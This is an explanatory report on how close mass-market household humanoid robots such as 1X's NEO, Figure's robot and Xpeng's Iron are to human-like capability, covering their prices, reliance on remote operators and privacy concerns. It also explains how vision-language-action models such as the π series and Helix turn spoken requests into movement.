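# Mass-produced consumer machines with human-like intelligence: how close they are and who is paying for them

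## What would count as a consumer machine with human-like intelligence?

A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a private home. Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers for more than twenty years, but each does only one job. The Californian robotics firms 1X and Figure, the American carmaker Tesla and the Chinese carmaker Xpeng are now developing far more general robots of roughly human shape, which they expect will eventually clean, fold laundry, fetch things and follow spoken instructions.

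The claim that consumer machines will soon have human-like intelligence is hard to judge because people mean different things by it. For instance, Xpeng's co-president said in November 2026 that its robot would reach homes in "one to two years" (Poultney, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*, 2026). A robot could meet that schedule and still do only two or three chores, or do them only while a technician controls it remotely.

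A consumer machine is a physical product that a company sells or leases to private households. This definition excludes industrial robots and driverless taxis, which stay in their operators' fleets. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots worldwide in 2025. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, is a borderline case. It sends humanoid robots into private homes to clean, but customers pay for a visit rather than a machine, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

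A consumer machine has human-like intelligence if it can do the range of everyday tasks an ordinary adult can do, in an unfamiliar place, from spoken instructions and without remote human help. It does not need to look or walk like a human, and whether it has experiences is irrelevant to this definition. Advertising is often looser. In its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X claims "Human Level Dexterity" for its home robot NEO because the robot's hands have 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways of moving. But dexterity ordinarily means skill in handling objects with the fingers, including control of force and use of touch, and a hand can have all the joints it needs without having much of that skill.

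### Conversation, driving and housework

A smart speaker that converses well has command of language. Its replies come from a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. The speaker only takes in and produces words, so the user has to do whatever needs doing afterwards. A poor answer usually does little harm because the user can ask again.

Unlike a speaker, a self-driving car perceives a changing scene and acts on it at speed, with lives at stake. SlashGear's *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* mentions in passing that Waymo already has thousands of these vehicles in American cities. But each car performs a single task, on roads that governments have marked and signposted for drivers, and it mainly steers, accelerates and brakes. It also doesn't have to handle objects, since driving well means avoiding contact with them.

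Housework requires handling objects. A robot cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the sponge, work out which cupboard holds the plates, grip a wet glass without dropping or breaking it, and notice when something has gone wrong. It also has to coordinate far more moving parts than a car has. Xpeng's humanoid, Iron, has 76 degrees of freedom, including 21 in each hand, according to Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled*. Homes also differ from one another. Towels vary in size and material, beds sit at different heights and objects lie half hidden, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. Even the same home changes from day to day, a difficulty that Guo Renjie, founder of the robotics company Zeroth, stresses in Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*.

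Even within one robot, separate systems can handle conversation and physical work, so fluent conversation is almost no evidence that the robot can empty a dishwasher. 1X gives NEO a language model for conversation and a separate model for chores. XPENG (2026) describes three layers in Iron: one for reasoning and planning, one for quick decisions about its surroundings, and one for direct control of the hardware. Xpeng's co-president, Brian Gu, told CNBC that the hardest part is combining these abilities so that a robot can talk and handle objects while walking, without losing its balance or attention (Leon, *Humanoid Robots Could Be Doing Your Laundry and Dishes Within Two Years*).

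### Four conditions for the strong claim

The strong claim is that a household will be able to buy a machine that does what a capable adult does around the house. For that to be true, a single machine has to meet four conditions.

1. It does a broad range of tasks. An ordinary adult can wash up, change a bed, sort laundry and wipe a table, and can also take on a small job that nobody listed in advance, such as getting a toy out from under the sofa. The machine need not repair the boiler, since most adults cannot do that either.
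2. It works in unseen homes. An unseen home is one from which the model that controls the robot had no data in training. A new cleaner has to hear where the bin bags are and which room to leave alone, and a robot may need telling too. What it may not need is a team of engineers who first collect recordings in the house.
3. It works without remote human help. Instructions from the household are fine. A technician who watches through the robot's cameras and moves its arms is another matter, because part of the intelligence at work is then the technician's. Someone also has to pay for the technician's time, and a stranger sees the inside of the home.
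4. Its price and volume make it an ordinary product. Nobody has agreed on a threshold, but the things households already buy or lease give a rough scale, with a washing machine near the bottom and a family car near the top. For volume, the number of robots shipped to buyers, the number installed in homes and the number in regular use can differ widely. Factory output is a different count again: Figure put robots it had built to uses that included internal development and data collection, and Engadget warns against reading its production total as customer deliveries.

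A company can often meet one condition more easily by giving up another. With a remote operator, a robot can attempt many chores in an unfamiliar home straight away, but it is not acting independently. Independence is much easier to achieve if the robot does only a single simple job, which means giving up breadth.

Robot vacuum cleaners do one narrow job. DJI sells one in Europe called the Romo, which DroneXL (2025) describes as fully autonomous and priced at a fraction of what a humanoid costs. It cleans floors its designers have never seen, without a remote operator, and robot vacuums are ordinary household goods. The Romo therefore does well on three of the conditions, but no one would credit it with human-like intelligence, because it cannot pick up a sock, open a cupboard or wash a plate. 1X, by contrast, aims NEO at chores in general but offers remote supervision by a company "Expert"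 for complex tasks the robot does not know.

### Terms that recur in the evidence

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, and moves on legs or wheels. Companies favour this shape because people designed doors, stairs, tools and kitchens for human bodies. The shape is not one of the four conditions, so a robot of another shape that did the housework would satisfy the claim just as well. A steady walk is also little evidence that a robot qualifies. Vargas (2026) says in *Home robots can already walk* that the difficulty is handling objects like glassware, and that even a hand with touch sensors and force control needs reliable autonomy to be useful for chores.

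A robot foundation model is one large neural network, trained on many robots and tasks, that its developers mean to use as a robot's general controller. Researchers also use the term "generalist robot policy", where a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one model takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements. This design is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers commonly start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with words, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes training collections that span hundreds of tasks, with variations in the objects, lighting, camera angle and the robot's own body.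 *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) states that a capable model of this kind "is expected to faithfully generalize across tasks and platforms", but whether a given model does so has to be tested.

The recordings are called demonstration data. Each one shows a person or a remotely controlled robot doing a task. Robot recordings pair the camera images from each moment with the movement that followed, and from many such pairs the network learns which movement to make when it sees something similar. Most general robot controllers learn mainly from robot demonstrations, though *π0.7* (2026) lists earlier work that benefited from adding web data, first-person video and data from robots acting on their own.

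Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, often through a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. At Tau, a human pilot performs the motions for jobs such as making beds, and sensors pass them to the robot, which copies them. This gets the chore done and also produces demonstration data for a later model that may need less help. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X defends teleoperation as a temporary stage on the way to autonomy. Teleoperation also makes videos of robots hard to interpret, because a viewer usually cannot tell whether a robot has learned to fold a shirt or a person is controlling it. At a Tesla event in 2024, people turned out to be controlling the company's Optimus robots.

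Zero-shot means that a robot faces something new without further training for it, so the term is informative only if we know what was new. Figure used it for trials in which its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes. The homes and the objects in them were new to the model, but the robots had already been trained elsewhere for each task, according to Market Business News. Making a bed in an unfamiliar bedroom is a different test from making one without ever having learned how. Many evaluations are not zero-shot in either sense. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* presents LingBot-VLA, which received 130 further training episodes for each task before it was scored.

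The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Some researchers give partial credit instead, so a robot that puts nine of ten toys in the basket scores 90% rather than zero. Long chores are harder for robots because each step is another chance to fail. If a chore has twenty steps and a robot gets each one right 97% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the chore in about 54% of trials (0.97^20). At 99% per step, it will finish in about 82%. The ability to notice an error and try again can therefore matter as much as getting each step right the first time.

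A household would also judge a success rate more severely than a laboratory does. If a family asks for ten chores a day, a robot with a 95% success rate fails about once every two days, and a broken glass matters much more than a crooked towel. Buyers also care about qualities that a success rate doesn't cover, such as repeatability, speed and safety. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* reports that standard tests of general robot controllers concentrate on how well the controllers cope with unfamiliar conditions rather than on those qualities.

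### The dispute

Those who expect such machines soon argue that learned controllers now improve with data, as language models did. Working robots produce recordings that improve the model, and a better model increases demand for the robots. They also cite manufacturing, because each new robot is another source of data. Companies are already building the factories. When 1X opened one in California, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that more robots "mean the fastest path to physical AI" (1X, 2026).

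Sceptics answer that dexterity, reliability and safety improve much more slowly than demonstrations suggest. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids remain relatively clumsy even with a person's remote help, are heavy, can fall over, and have grippers that can pinch (cited in Attack of the Fanboy, *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has also named hands, durability and AI as open problems for Tesla's Optimus.

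## What can a household buy today, and how much does it do unaided?

As of December 2026, an American household can order 1X's NEO, a humanoid robot for chores, but there is no clear public record of one reaching a paying customer. Tesla does not yet sell Optimus, and Figure has only run trials in homes. The other products and services on sale to households are much narrower, such as an hour of cleaning by somebody else's robot, a talking torso without arms, or a robot vacuum cleaner.

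### What 1X is offering

1X opened orders for its NEO robot on 28 October 2025. According to 1X's launch post, buyers could pay $20,000 for early access, with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive a robot at some later date. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* adds that the purchase price includes a three-year warranty and that owners don't need a subscription. A refundable $200 deposit reserves a place in the queue.

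Subscription payments would total $17,964 over three years and would exceed the purchase price after about 40 months. Subscribing is therefore safer for anyone who doubts that a 2026 robot will still be worth having after the warranty ends, although it means waiting longer.

NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X states on its order page that NEO can carry 25 kg, but the limit for one arm is about 8 kg. The lower figure is more useful for housework, and would cover a full saucepan or a basket of washing. The battery lasts four hours, and six minutes of fast charging adds another hour. The hands can go under water, but the rest of the body only withstands splashes. These are all the manufacturer's own specifications.

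### What NEO does on its own

1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, as The Robot Report noted at the launch. These are short jobs, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. Fetching is the hardest because the robot has to find an object and grip it, but even that takes far fewer steps than clearing a table or changing a bed.

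The advertising goes further, saying owners can give NEO a list of chores, by voice or in an app, and leave it to fold laundry, tidy shelves and clean. Press accounts disagree about how much of this early owners will get. SlashGear expects the robot to arrive with a range of common chores already learned. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the product, says the first robots will manage only basic tasks alone and learn others over time. Cooking will be blocked entirely at first. 1X's order page supports the more modest version, since it promises early owners "basic autonomy".

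When NEO works unaided, a model called Redwood controls its legs and arms together. In 1X's videos, the robot walks up to a person, takes a mug and carries it to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. The videos show that NEO can do these things at least once, but not how often it fails.

In January 2026, 1X presented a second model, the 1X World Model, for tasks that had previously needed a human operator. The company showed NEO steaming and ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and scrubbing a plate. SMARTmania reports that NEO still had trouble pouring and that the model needed twelve seconds to plan five seconds of movement. If the robot has to stop and plan each time, five minutes of movement takes about seventeen minutes. That might be acceptable for ironing in an empty house, but much less so for tasks where someone is waiting, such as serving a drink.

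The best-known outside test predates that model. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters, and according to SlashGear the robot completed no task by itself. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. SMARTmania, evidently describing the same test, reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and that it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

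1X was not ready to show NEO working on its own, so the test did not measure the robot's autonomy. Because a human was controlling NEO remotely, its slowness must have come from its body, the remote connection or the operator's lack of practice. At two minutes a garment, a load of twenty would take forty minutes. If the body is the cause, a better AI model would not necessarily make NEO faster.

The result is also more than a year old, and 1X has changed the robot since. In July 2026, Vargas described new hands with force control and touch sensors. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said NEO would do most tasks autonomously by late 2026, though he admitted the quality would not be great at first. A simple check would be to repeat the Journal's test in a customer's home with no operator connected.

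### What the remote operator sees

For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee. 1X calls this Scheduled Expert Mode. SMARTmania describes the procedure:

1. The owner chooses a time. The employee, who works in the United States, cannot connect whenever he or she likes.
2. At that time the owner lets the employee in, with a spoken command or on a phone.
3. The light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour, so that anyone in the room can see that a person is in control.
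4. The employee watches through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at roughly the eye level of an adult, and moves the robot with a virtual-reality headset.

1X's example of a job NEO needs help with is getting the house ready for dinner guests, which has many connected steps. The help session also gives 1X demonstration data, so NEO should need less help next time. Owners can also put on a headset and pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world.

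Booking a session works well for jobs people can plan, but it is little use when a child has just knocked over a glass of milk. The household then has to rely on what NEO can do alone or clean up without it.

The arrangement also lets a stranger look around the home. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark areas that the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table or the dirty dishes in the sink, and that the robot will not clean a bathroom its owner has closed to it, even when nobody is watching.

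Even without a remote session, NEO occasionally sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task. The company says it does not store this data there, and that it will not sell shared data or use it to build profiles of users. Owners can at any time forbid 1X to use their data for training, and the robot is supposed to keep working if they do.

Børnich nonetheless speaks of a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes because 1X cannot improve the robot without it. Every early owner who refuses makes it harder for 1X to deliver the autonomy it has promised to all of them.

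Images taken by robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes have leaked before. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 took pictures in testers' homes to train the company's software. The testers had agreed to the data collection. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of these workers shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the company that organised the labelling both said that sharing the images broke their contracts. Prospective NEO owners therefore have reason to ask who handles the recordings afterwards, as well as who operates the robot remotely.

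### Has anyone received a NEO?

Børnich wrote in 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) on 30 April 2026 that some customers would get their NEO robot that year and others later. At the time, robots from the factory in Hayward, California, were going to the company's research laboratory and to employees, who tested them in their own homes. 1X plans to begin deliveries outside the United States in 2027.

No owner's review of 1X's NEO had come to light by December 2026. Employees' home trials are a poor substitute for reports from paying customers, because employees can ask the engineers for help and have good reasons to be patient. Until owners' reviews appear, outsiders must rely mostly on 1X's claims about what NEO does in an ordinary house.

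1X says that customers reserved its first year of production, 10,000 robots, in five days. Each reservation took a refundable $200 deposit, so the deposits total $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer pays the full $20,000 price. The reservations show that thousands of people are interested, but not yet how many will buy the robot.

Production was also still small in April. The factory was working up to a rate of 10,000 robots a year and had made 17,000 motors since it opened. The order page lists 75 degrees of freedom for NEO, so if each uses one motor, those motors would be enough for about 225 robots, as a rough estimate.

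### What else is on the market

Households in San Francisco can hire a robot to clean their home instead of buying one. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The price of a NEO would buy 333 hours, or more than six hours a week for a year. But as the previous section explained, a human pilot performs the motions for jobs such as making beds.

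The cheapest cleaning service a household can currently get from a robotics company is done by a person. Asimov, a rival startup, sends a human cleaner covered in sensors. The first three-hour visit is free, and later ones start at $10 an hour. Asimov charges so little because it wants the recordings, and a home it has not recorded before is worth more to it than a repeat visit.

Realbotix, a company in Las Vegas, sells humanoids that might provide company but do no housework. Its tabletop model costs $11,950 and has a moving head and face but no arms. It holds conversations using a mixture of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. New Atlas' *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* reports that owners must also subscribe, and that the basic plan of $19.99 a month covers ten hours of talk, or about twenty minutes a day. The company plans to make 225 tabletop humanoids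 and 25 full-body ones, priced at $59,950 each, for delivery in 2027. The $199 reservation fee is non-refundable.

Chinese manufacturers sell humanoids in larger numbers, and their prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the biggest makers, dropped from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, or about $23,000 at the newspaper's exchange rate. That is not far above the price of NEO. The drop may partly reflect sales of more small models rather than price cuts, and the average does not show what any particular robot costs. A laboratory now pays a big Chinese maker about $50,000 for a machine comparable to a research robot that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s.

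These robots are athletic enough to have competed in the high jump and table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026. But Hindustan Times judges that performing is effectively the only job they do at any scale. A household that bought one would own a physically capable robot with no established ability to do chores.

American buyers may also find these robots harder to get. Inc. Russia reports that since July 2026, foreign humanoids and other mobile robots, including European ones, have needed "conditional approval" from the US Department of War to enter the American market, unless the model was already approved. Neura Robotics, a German company, asks about $110,000 for the latest version of its 4NE1 humanoid and advertises a price of $62,000 each for orders of at least 20. Both prices are well above those of household goods.

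The table sets these products beside a robot vacuum and two humanoids that companies have shown but do not yet sell to households.

| Machine | Price | Status in December 2026 | Housework without remote help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | On pre-order; no confirmed customer delivery | Promised: opening doors, fetching items, turning off lights |
| Tau cleaning visit | $60 an hour | Sold as a service in San Francisco | A person pilots the robot for jobs such as making beds |
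| Realbotix tabletop humanoid | $11,950, plus at least $19.99 a month | On pre-order for 2027 | None; it talks |
| Unitree humanoids | About $23,000 on average in 2025 | Sold | No established household use |
| Xpeng Iron | Not yet sold to households | Shown; Xpeng expects it in homes in one to two years | Not yet known |
| Tesla Optimus | Not yet on sale | Shown | Not yet known |
| DJI Romo robot vacuum | A fraction of the price of a humanoid | Sold | Cleans floors |

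### How many humanoids there are, and what they are for

About 7,000 humanoid robots were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that collects data from suppliers and national associations. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains how the federation counts them. A humanoid must look human-like and operate autonomously in a place designed for people, but it does not need legs. The federation excludes consumer and military humanoids, so the total would not include a NEO even if one had reached a customer.

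Humanoids are still a tiny part of robotics, even in the workplaces where companies have been trying them. In 2024, factories installed around 542,000 ordinary industrial robots, and businesses bought an estimated 199,000 service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning.

Many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said research institutions had bought many of them, as had companies that wanted to generate training data for AI models. Carmakers were among the important early customers but were running pilots with a handful of robots in a plant, or at most a few dozen.

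In October 2026, Bloomberg reported a higher estimate of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, with only the low thousands working. The two totals are hard to reconcile exactly because one counts installed robots and the other counts sales for professional use, which may not cover the same machines. By both estimates, most humanoids were not yet doing a regular job.

Humanoid shipments grew in 2026, but the size of the increase is less clear. Inc. Russia reports that AgiBot, a Shanghai manufacturer, accounted for 44% of shipments in the first half of the year, "about 8,400 robots". That figure could be AgiBot's own shipments, which would mean all makers together shipped about 19,000 humanoids in those six months, or it could be the total for all makers, which would mean AgiBot shipped about 3,700.

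Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026. Even on the more generous reading of first-half shipments, manufacturers would have had to ship 71,000 in the second half to reach that total, nearly four times as many as in the first. The bank and Inc. Russia's source may define a humanoid differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The mix of uses had not changed much either. According to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, cited by Hindustan Times, over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research or gathering training data. All other uses, including factories, warehouses and homes, made up the rest.

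Shipment figures call for particular caution because some of the demand for robots comes from data collection. AgiBot has run a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" since 2024, where people remotely control robots in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Robots sent to such sites count as shipments, but their job is to help make later robots useful. Growth in these shipments shows that companies are investing heavily in the problem, but not that the robots can already do the work.

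Robot vacuum cleaners sell in the millions every year, and they make a humanoid harder to justify. As SMARTmania observes, a household can have its floors vacuumed for a fraction of the price of the humanoid NEO, so the reason to buy a humanoid is more complicated work, for which NEO still depends most on a human operator wearing a headset.

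## How do these machines turn a spoken request into movement?

A robot that works without a remote operator needs software that turns a request and a stream of camera images into joint movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has published detailed descriptions of such software, its π series of vision-language-action models (VLAs), from π0 in 2024 to π0.7 in 2026. With these descriptions, a reader can trace a request such as "put the dishes away" from the words to the motors.

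### From a request to a subtask

The π models take text, so a speech-recognition program first transcribes what the owner says. Software then cuts the text into short pieces and the camera images into small square patches, and turns each piece or patch into a list of numbers called a token. The positions of the robot's joints become tokens too. Because all three are in the same form, a single network can relate the word "dishes" to the patches that show a plate, and the plate to the position of the gripper.

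The main part of that network is a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect pictures with words. Without it, the robot would have to learn from its own recordings what a drying rack looks like. According to *π0.7*, the model starts from Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), including 400 million for processing images. Physical Intelligence adds an "action expert" of 860 million parameters to produce movements, for a total of about 5 billion.

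"Put the dishes away" is too broad to translate directly into motion. As Black, Brown and colleagues explain in *π0.5*, the model therefore first writes itself a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then works out the movements for it. They express this as a product of two probabilities:

p(A, s | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) × p(A | o, s)

Here ℓ is the request, o is what the robot currently observes, s is the subtask and A is the movement. The vertical bar means "given". In π0.5 the request affects the movement only through the subtask, so a robot that chooses the wrong subtask will fail however good its motor control is. π0.7 passes both the request and the subtask to the action expert.

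A person can also supply the subtasks. Physical Intelligence's staff talked π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", although they had collected no robot recordings of that job. They then used the instructions to train a model that chooses the subtasks, and the robot could then work without the coach. Households might find this a natural way to teach a robot. But the person does the planning during coaching, so a coached demonstration is evidence that the robot can understand instructions and carry out the movements, but not that it can work on its own.

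### From a subtask to joint targets

The action expert produces an "action chunk", a short sequence of target positions for the joints. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, which last one second on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. It repeats this until it is holding the plate, then moves on to the next subtask.

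Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, pushing harder the further a joint is from its target and slowing it as it approaches. The household robots that Black and colleagues used have two arms on a wheeled base. Each step of a chunk contains 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions, so whether the arm avoids an open cupboard door depends entirely on what the network has learned.

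### Learning by imitation

VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of

log p(A | o, ℓ)

over all the examples, where p is now the probability that the network gives to the recorded movement A.

People demonstrate the same job in different ways. One person may pick up a plate by its left edge and another by its right. A network that gives a single best guess may average the two and reach for the middle. The π models avoid this with flow matching, a technique also used to generate images. The network starts from random numbers and turns them into a complete movement in a few steps. Depending on those numbers, the robot may grasp the left edge or the right, and either works.

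*π0* (2024) sets out the method. During training, a program takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ runs from 0, where X is pure noise, to 1, where X is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Training minimises the average of

‖v(X, τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

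where v is the network's prediction and A − ε is the correct direction. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the error in each number and adds up the results. The average runs over recordings, noise and values of τ. (The paper prints the correct direction as ε − A, but that sign does not fit its own rule for generating movements, which follows.)

When the robot is working there is no recorded movement to copy. The network starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

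new X = X + δ × v(X, τ, o, ℓ)

where δ is the size of each step. π0 takes ten steps, so δ is 0.1, while π0.7 takes five, so δ is 0.2.

For example, a demonstrator might move one joint to 0.80 at one moment, on a scale where most positions lie between −1 and 1, while the random noise is −0.40. At τ = 0.2 the mixture is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × (−0.40) = −0.16. The correct direction is 0.80 − (−0.40) = 1.20. If the network predicts 1.00, its squared error is 0.04, and training changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Once the network has learned to predict 1.20, a step of 0.2 takes the joint target from −0.16 to 0.08, and three more steps take it to 0.80. π0 does this for 18 numbers at each of 50 moments, or 900 numbers at once.

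Physical Intelligence also trains the vision-language part to predict movements as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Black and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this can make training much faster. But generating the tokens one by one is too slow to control a robot, so the robot uses the flow-matching output. In π0.7, the training signal from the action expert does not alter the vision-language part, which learns from the more stable task of predicting tokens.

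### Quality labels, subgoal images and memory

A robot that imitates every recording will also imitate the clumsy ones, so Physical Intelligence labels π0.7's training episodes with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the recording. Human annotators supply the scores and mark the mistakes. An example prompt for peeling vegetables includes "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Speed here is the episode's length in steps, so 8000 means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

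When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recorded episodes reached. The labels let the model learn from a failed attempt without treating it as an example to follow. In the company's laundry-folding experiment, a version without the labels could get worse when it trained on a larger but poorer set of recordings, while the version with labels kept improving. Requesting top quality can only bring out skills that the model has already learned.

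An instruction like "pick up the plate" also leaves out much of what the movement requires, such as where to grip. π0.7 can fill in these details with subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, for example two fingers closed on the plate's rim. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates them from the current camera images and the subtask. The action expert then has the easier task of finding a movement that leads from the current view to the desired one. The robot requests new subgoal images when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

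Subgoal images were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the recordings only showed food going the other way, but they made little difference in short unfamiliar jobs such as pressing the plunger of a French press. Physical Intelligence made the images optional, and only a quarter of the training examples contained them.

π0.7's short-term memory consists of up to six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart. The image-processing part compresses them into no more tokens than a single image uses, which keeps the main network fast. These images can show a cup that the robot's arm has just hidden, but not a cupboard that it opened ten minutes ago. The model that chooses subtasks can also receive a list of earlier subtasks, which gives it some record of which dishes the robot has dealt with. Neither the images nor the list gives the robot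 a lasting memory of where a family keeps its bowls.

### Helix 02 and the problem of balance

The robots in Physical Intelligence's tests stand still or roll on wheels, but Figure's humanoid has to balance on two legs. Lifting a stack of plates shifts its balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system that divides control of the robot among three networks running at different speeds.

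- System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction and decides what to do next. Figure calls it slow but gives no frequency for this version. In the original system, which Figure's *Helix* describes, it was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that ran seven to nine times a second.
- System 1 turns sensor data into targets for every joint 200 times a second. It uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the joints.
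- System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets. It has only 10 million parameters and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Figure trained the network in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, where falls could not damage a robot. The company varied the simulated conditions to prepare the network for real ones. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

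Helix also differs from the π models in that System 2 passes System 1 a list of numbers instead of a written subtask. The numbers may carry details that a short phrase would leave out, but engineers cannot simply read them to find out why the robot opened the wrong cupboard, for example. Figure trained the original Helix to predict movements directly, without flow matching.

The touch sensors could be an advantage in handling dishes. They respond to forces as small as three grams, according to Figure, and the palm cameras can see objects that the hand hides from the head cameras. The π0.7 robots have wrist cameras and two-jaw grippers, but Physical Intelligence doesn't list touch sensors among their inputs.

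Figure's main demonstration comes close to this request. In a four-minute video, its robot empties a dishwasher, puts the dishes in cupboards and reloads the machine, in a sequence of 61 actions. Figure says nobody intervened. The video is good evidence that the robot can combine walking, balancing and handling objects for several minutes, but Figure gives no success rate for the task.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

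A robot trained by imitation is vulnerable to its own small errors. If it grips a plate slightly too near the edge, the plate tilts. Few of its training demonstrations will probably include a tilting plate, so the network's next movement is likely to be worse, and the error grows.

Practice can correct this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of one's own actions. Their method, called RECAP, has four steps:

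1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
2. A second, smaller network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. It gives failed attempts a very low value.
3. A program compares these estimates before and after each movement, to find out whether the movement helped.
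4. The VLA trains on all the attempts, with the label "Advantage: positive" on the better movements and "Advantage: negative" on the others. At work, the robot's prompt asks for positive ones.

The comparison in the third step works as follows. Let V be minus the number of steps that the network expects to need. Over N steps in the middle of a task, the advantage is

−N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts 300 more steps, so V is −300. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230 more. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped a towel and the network now predicted 400 more steps, the advantage would be −50 − 400 + 300 = −150. The program labels a movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task.

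Human corrections always receive the positive label, on the assumption that an expert's corrections are good. Amin and colleagues note that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for finer qualities such as speed. To improve those, the robot needs to learn from its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failures.

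The gains came from practising one task at a time, with people judging the results. A family would not want to supervise hundreds of attempts at every chore. Physical Intelligence trained its general model, π0.7, partly on recordings of the specialised models at work, and it learned to match them on those tasks. A company could therefore do the practising in its own buildings. Practice is still easier with T-shirts than with wine glasses, which can break when a robot drops them.

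### Predicting images together with actions

A VLA learns how objects behave only indirectly, while learning which movement to make. A world action model also learns to predict what the cameras will see next. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives a compact definition:

(V, A) ~ p(V, A | h, ℓ)

V now stands for the future images and A for the movements, while h is the recent images and the robot's state, and ℓ is the instruction. The symbol ~ means that the model samples the images and movements together from one probability distribution. If asked to take a plate out of a rack, it would predict both the arm's motion and a view of the plate leaving the rack.

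Ordinary videos are useful for training robots because they show how water pours and plates slide, even though they don't record a robot's joint movements. Developers commonly start with a video generator trained on a large collection of such videos, adapt it to produce actions as well, and then train it on robot recordings, as described in *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026).

Some designs generate the future images first and use a separate network to work out the movements. Errors in the images then pass uncorrected into the movements, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Researchers have therefore moved towards training one network on both images and movements. π0.7 also uses generated images of the future, as subgoals, but a separate model makes them and the VLA does not have to follow them exactly.

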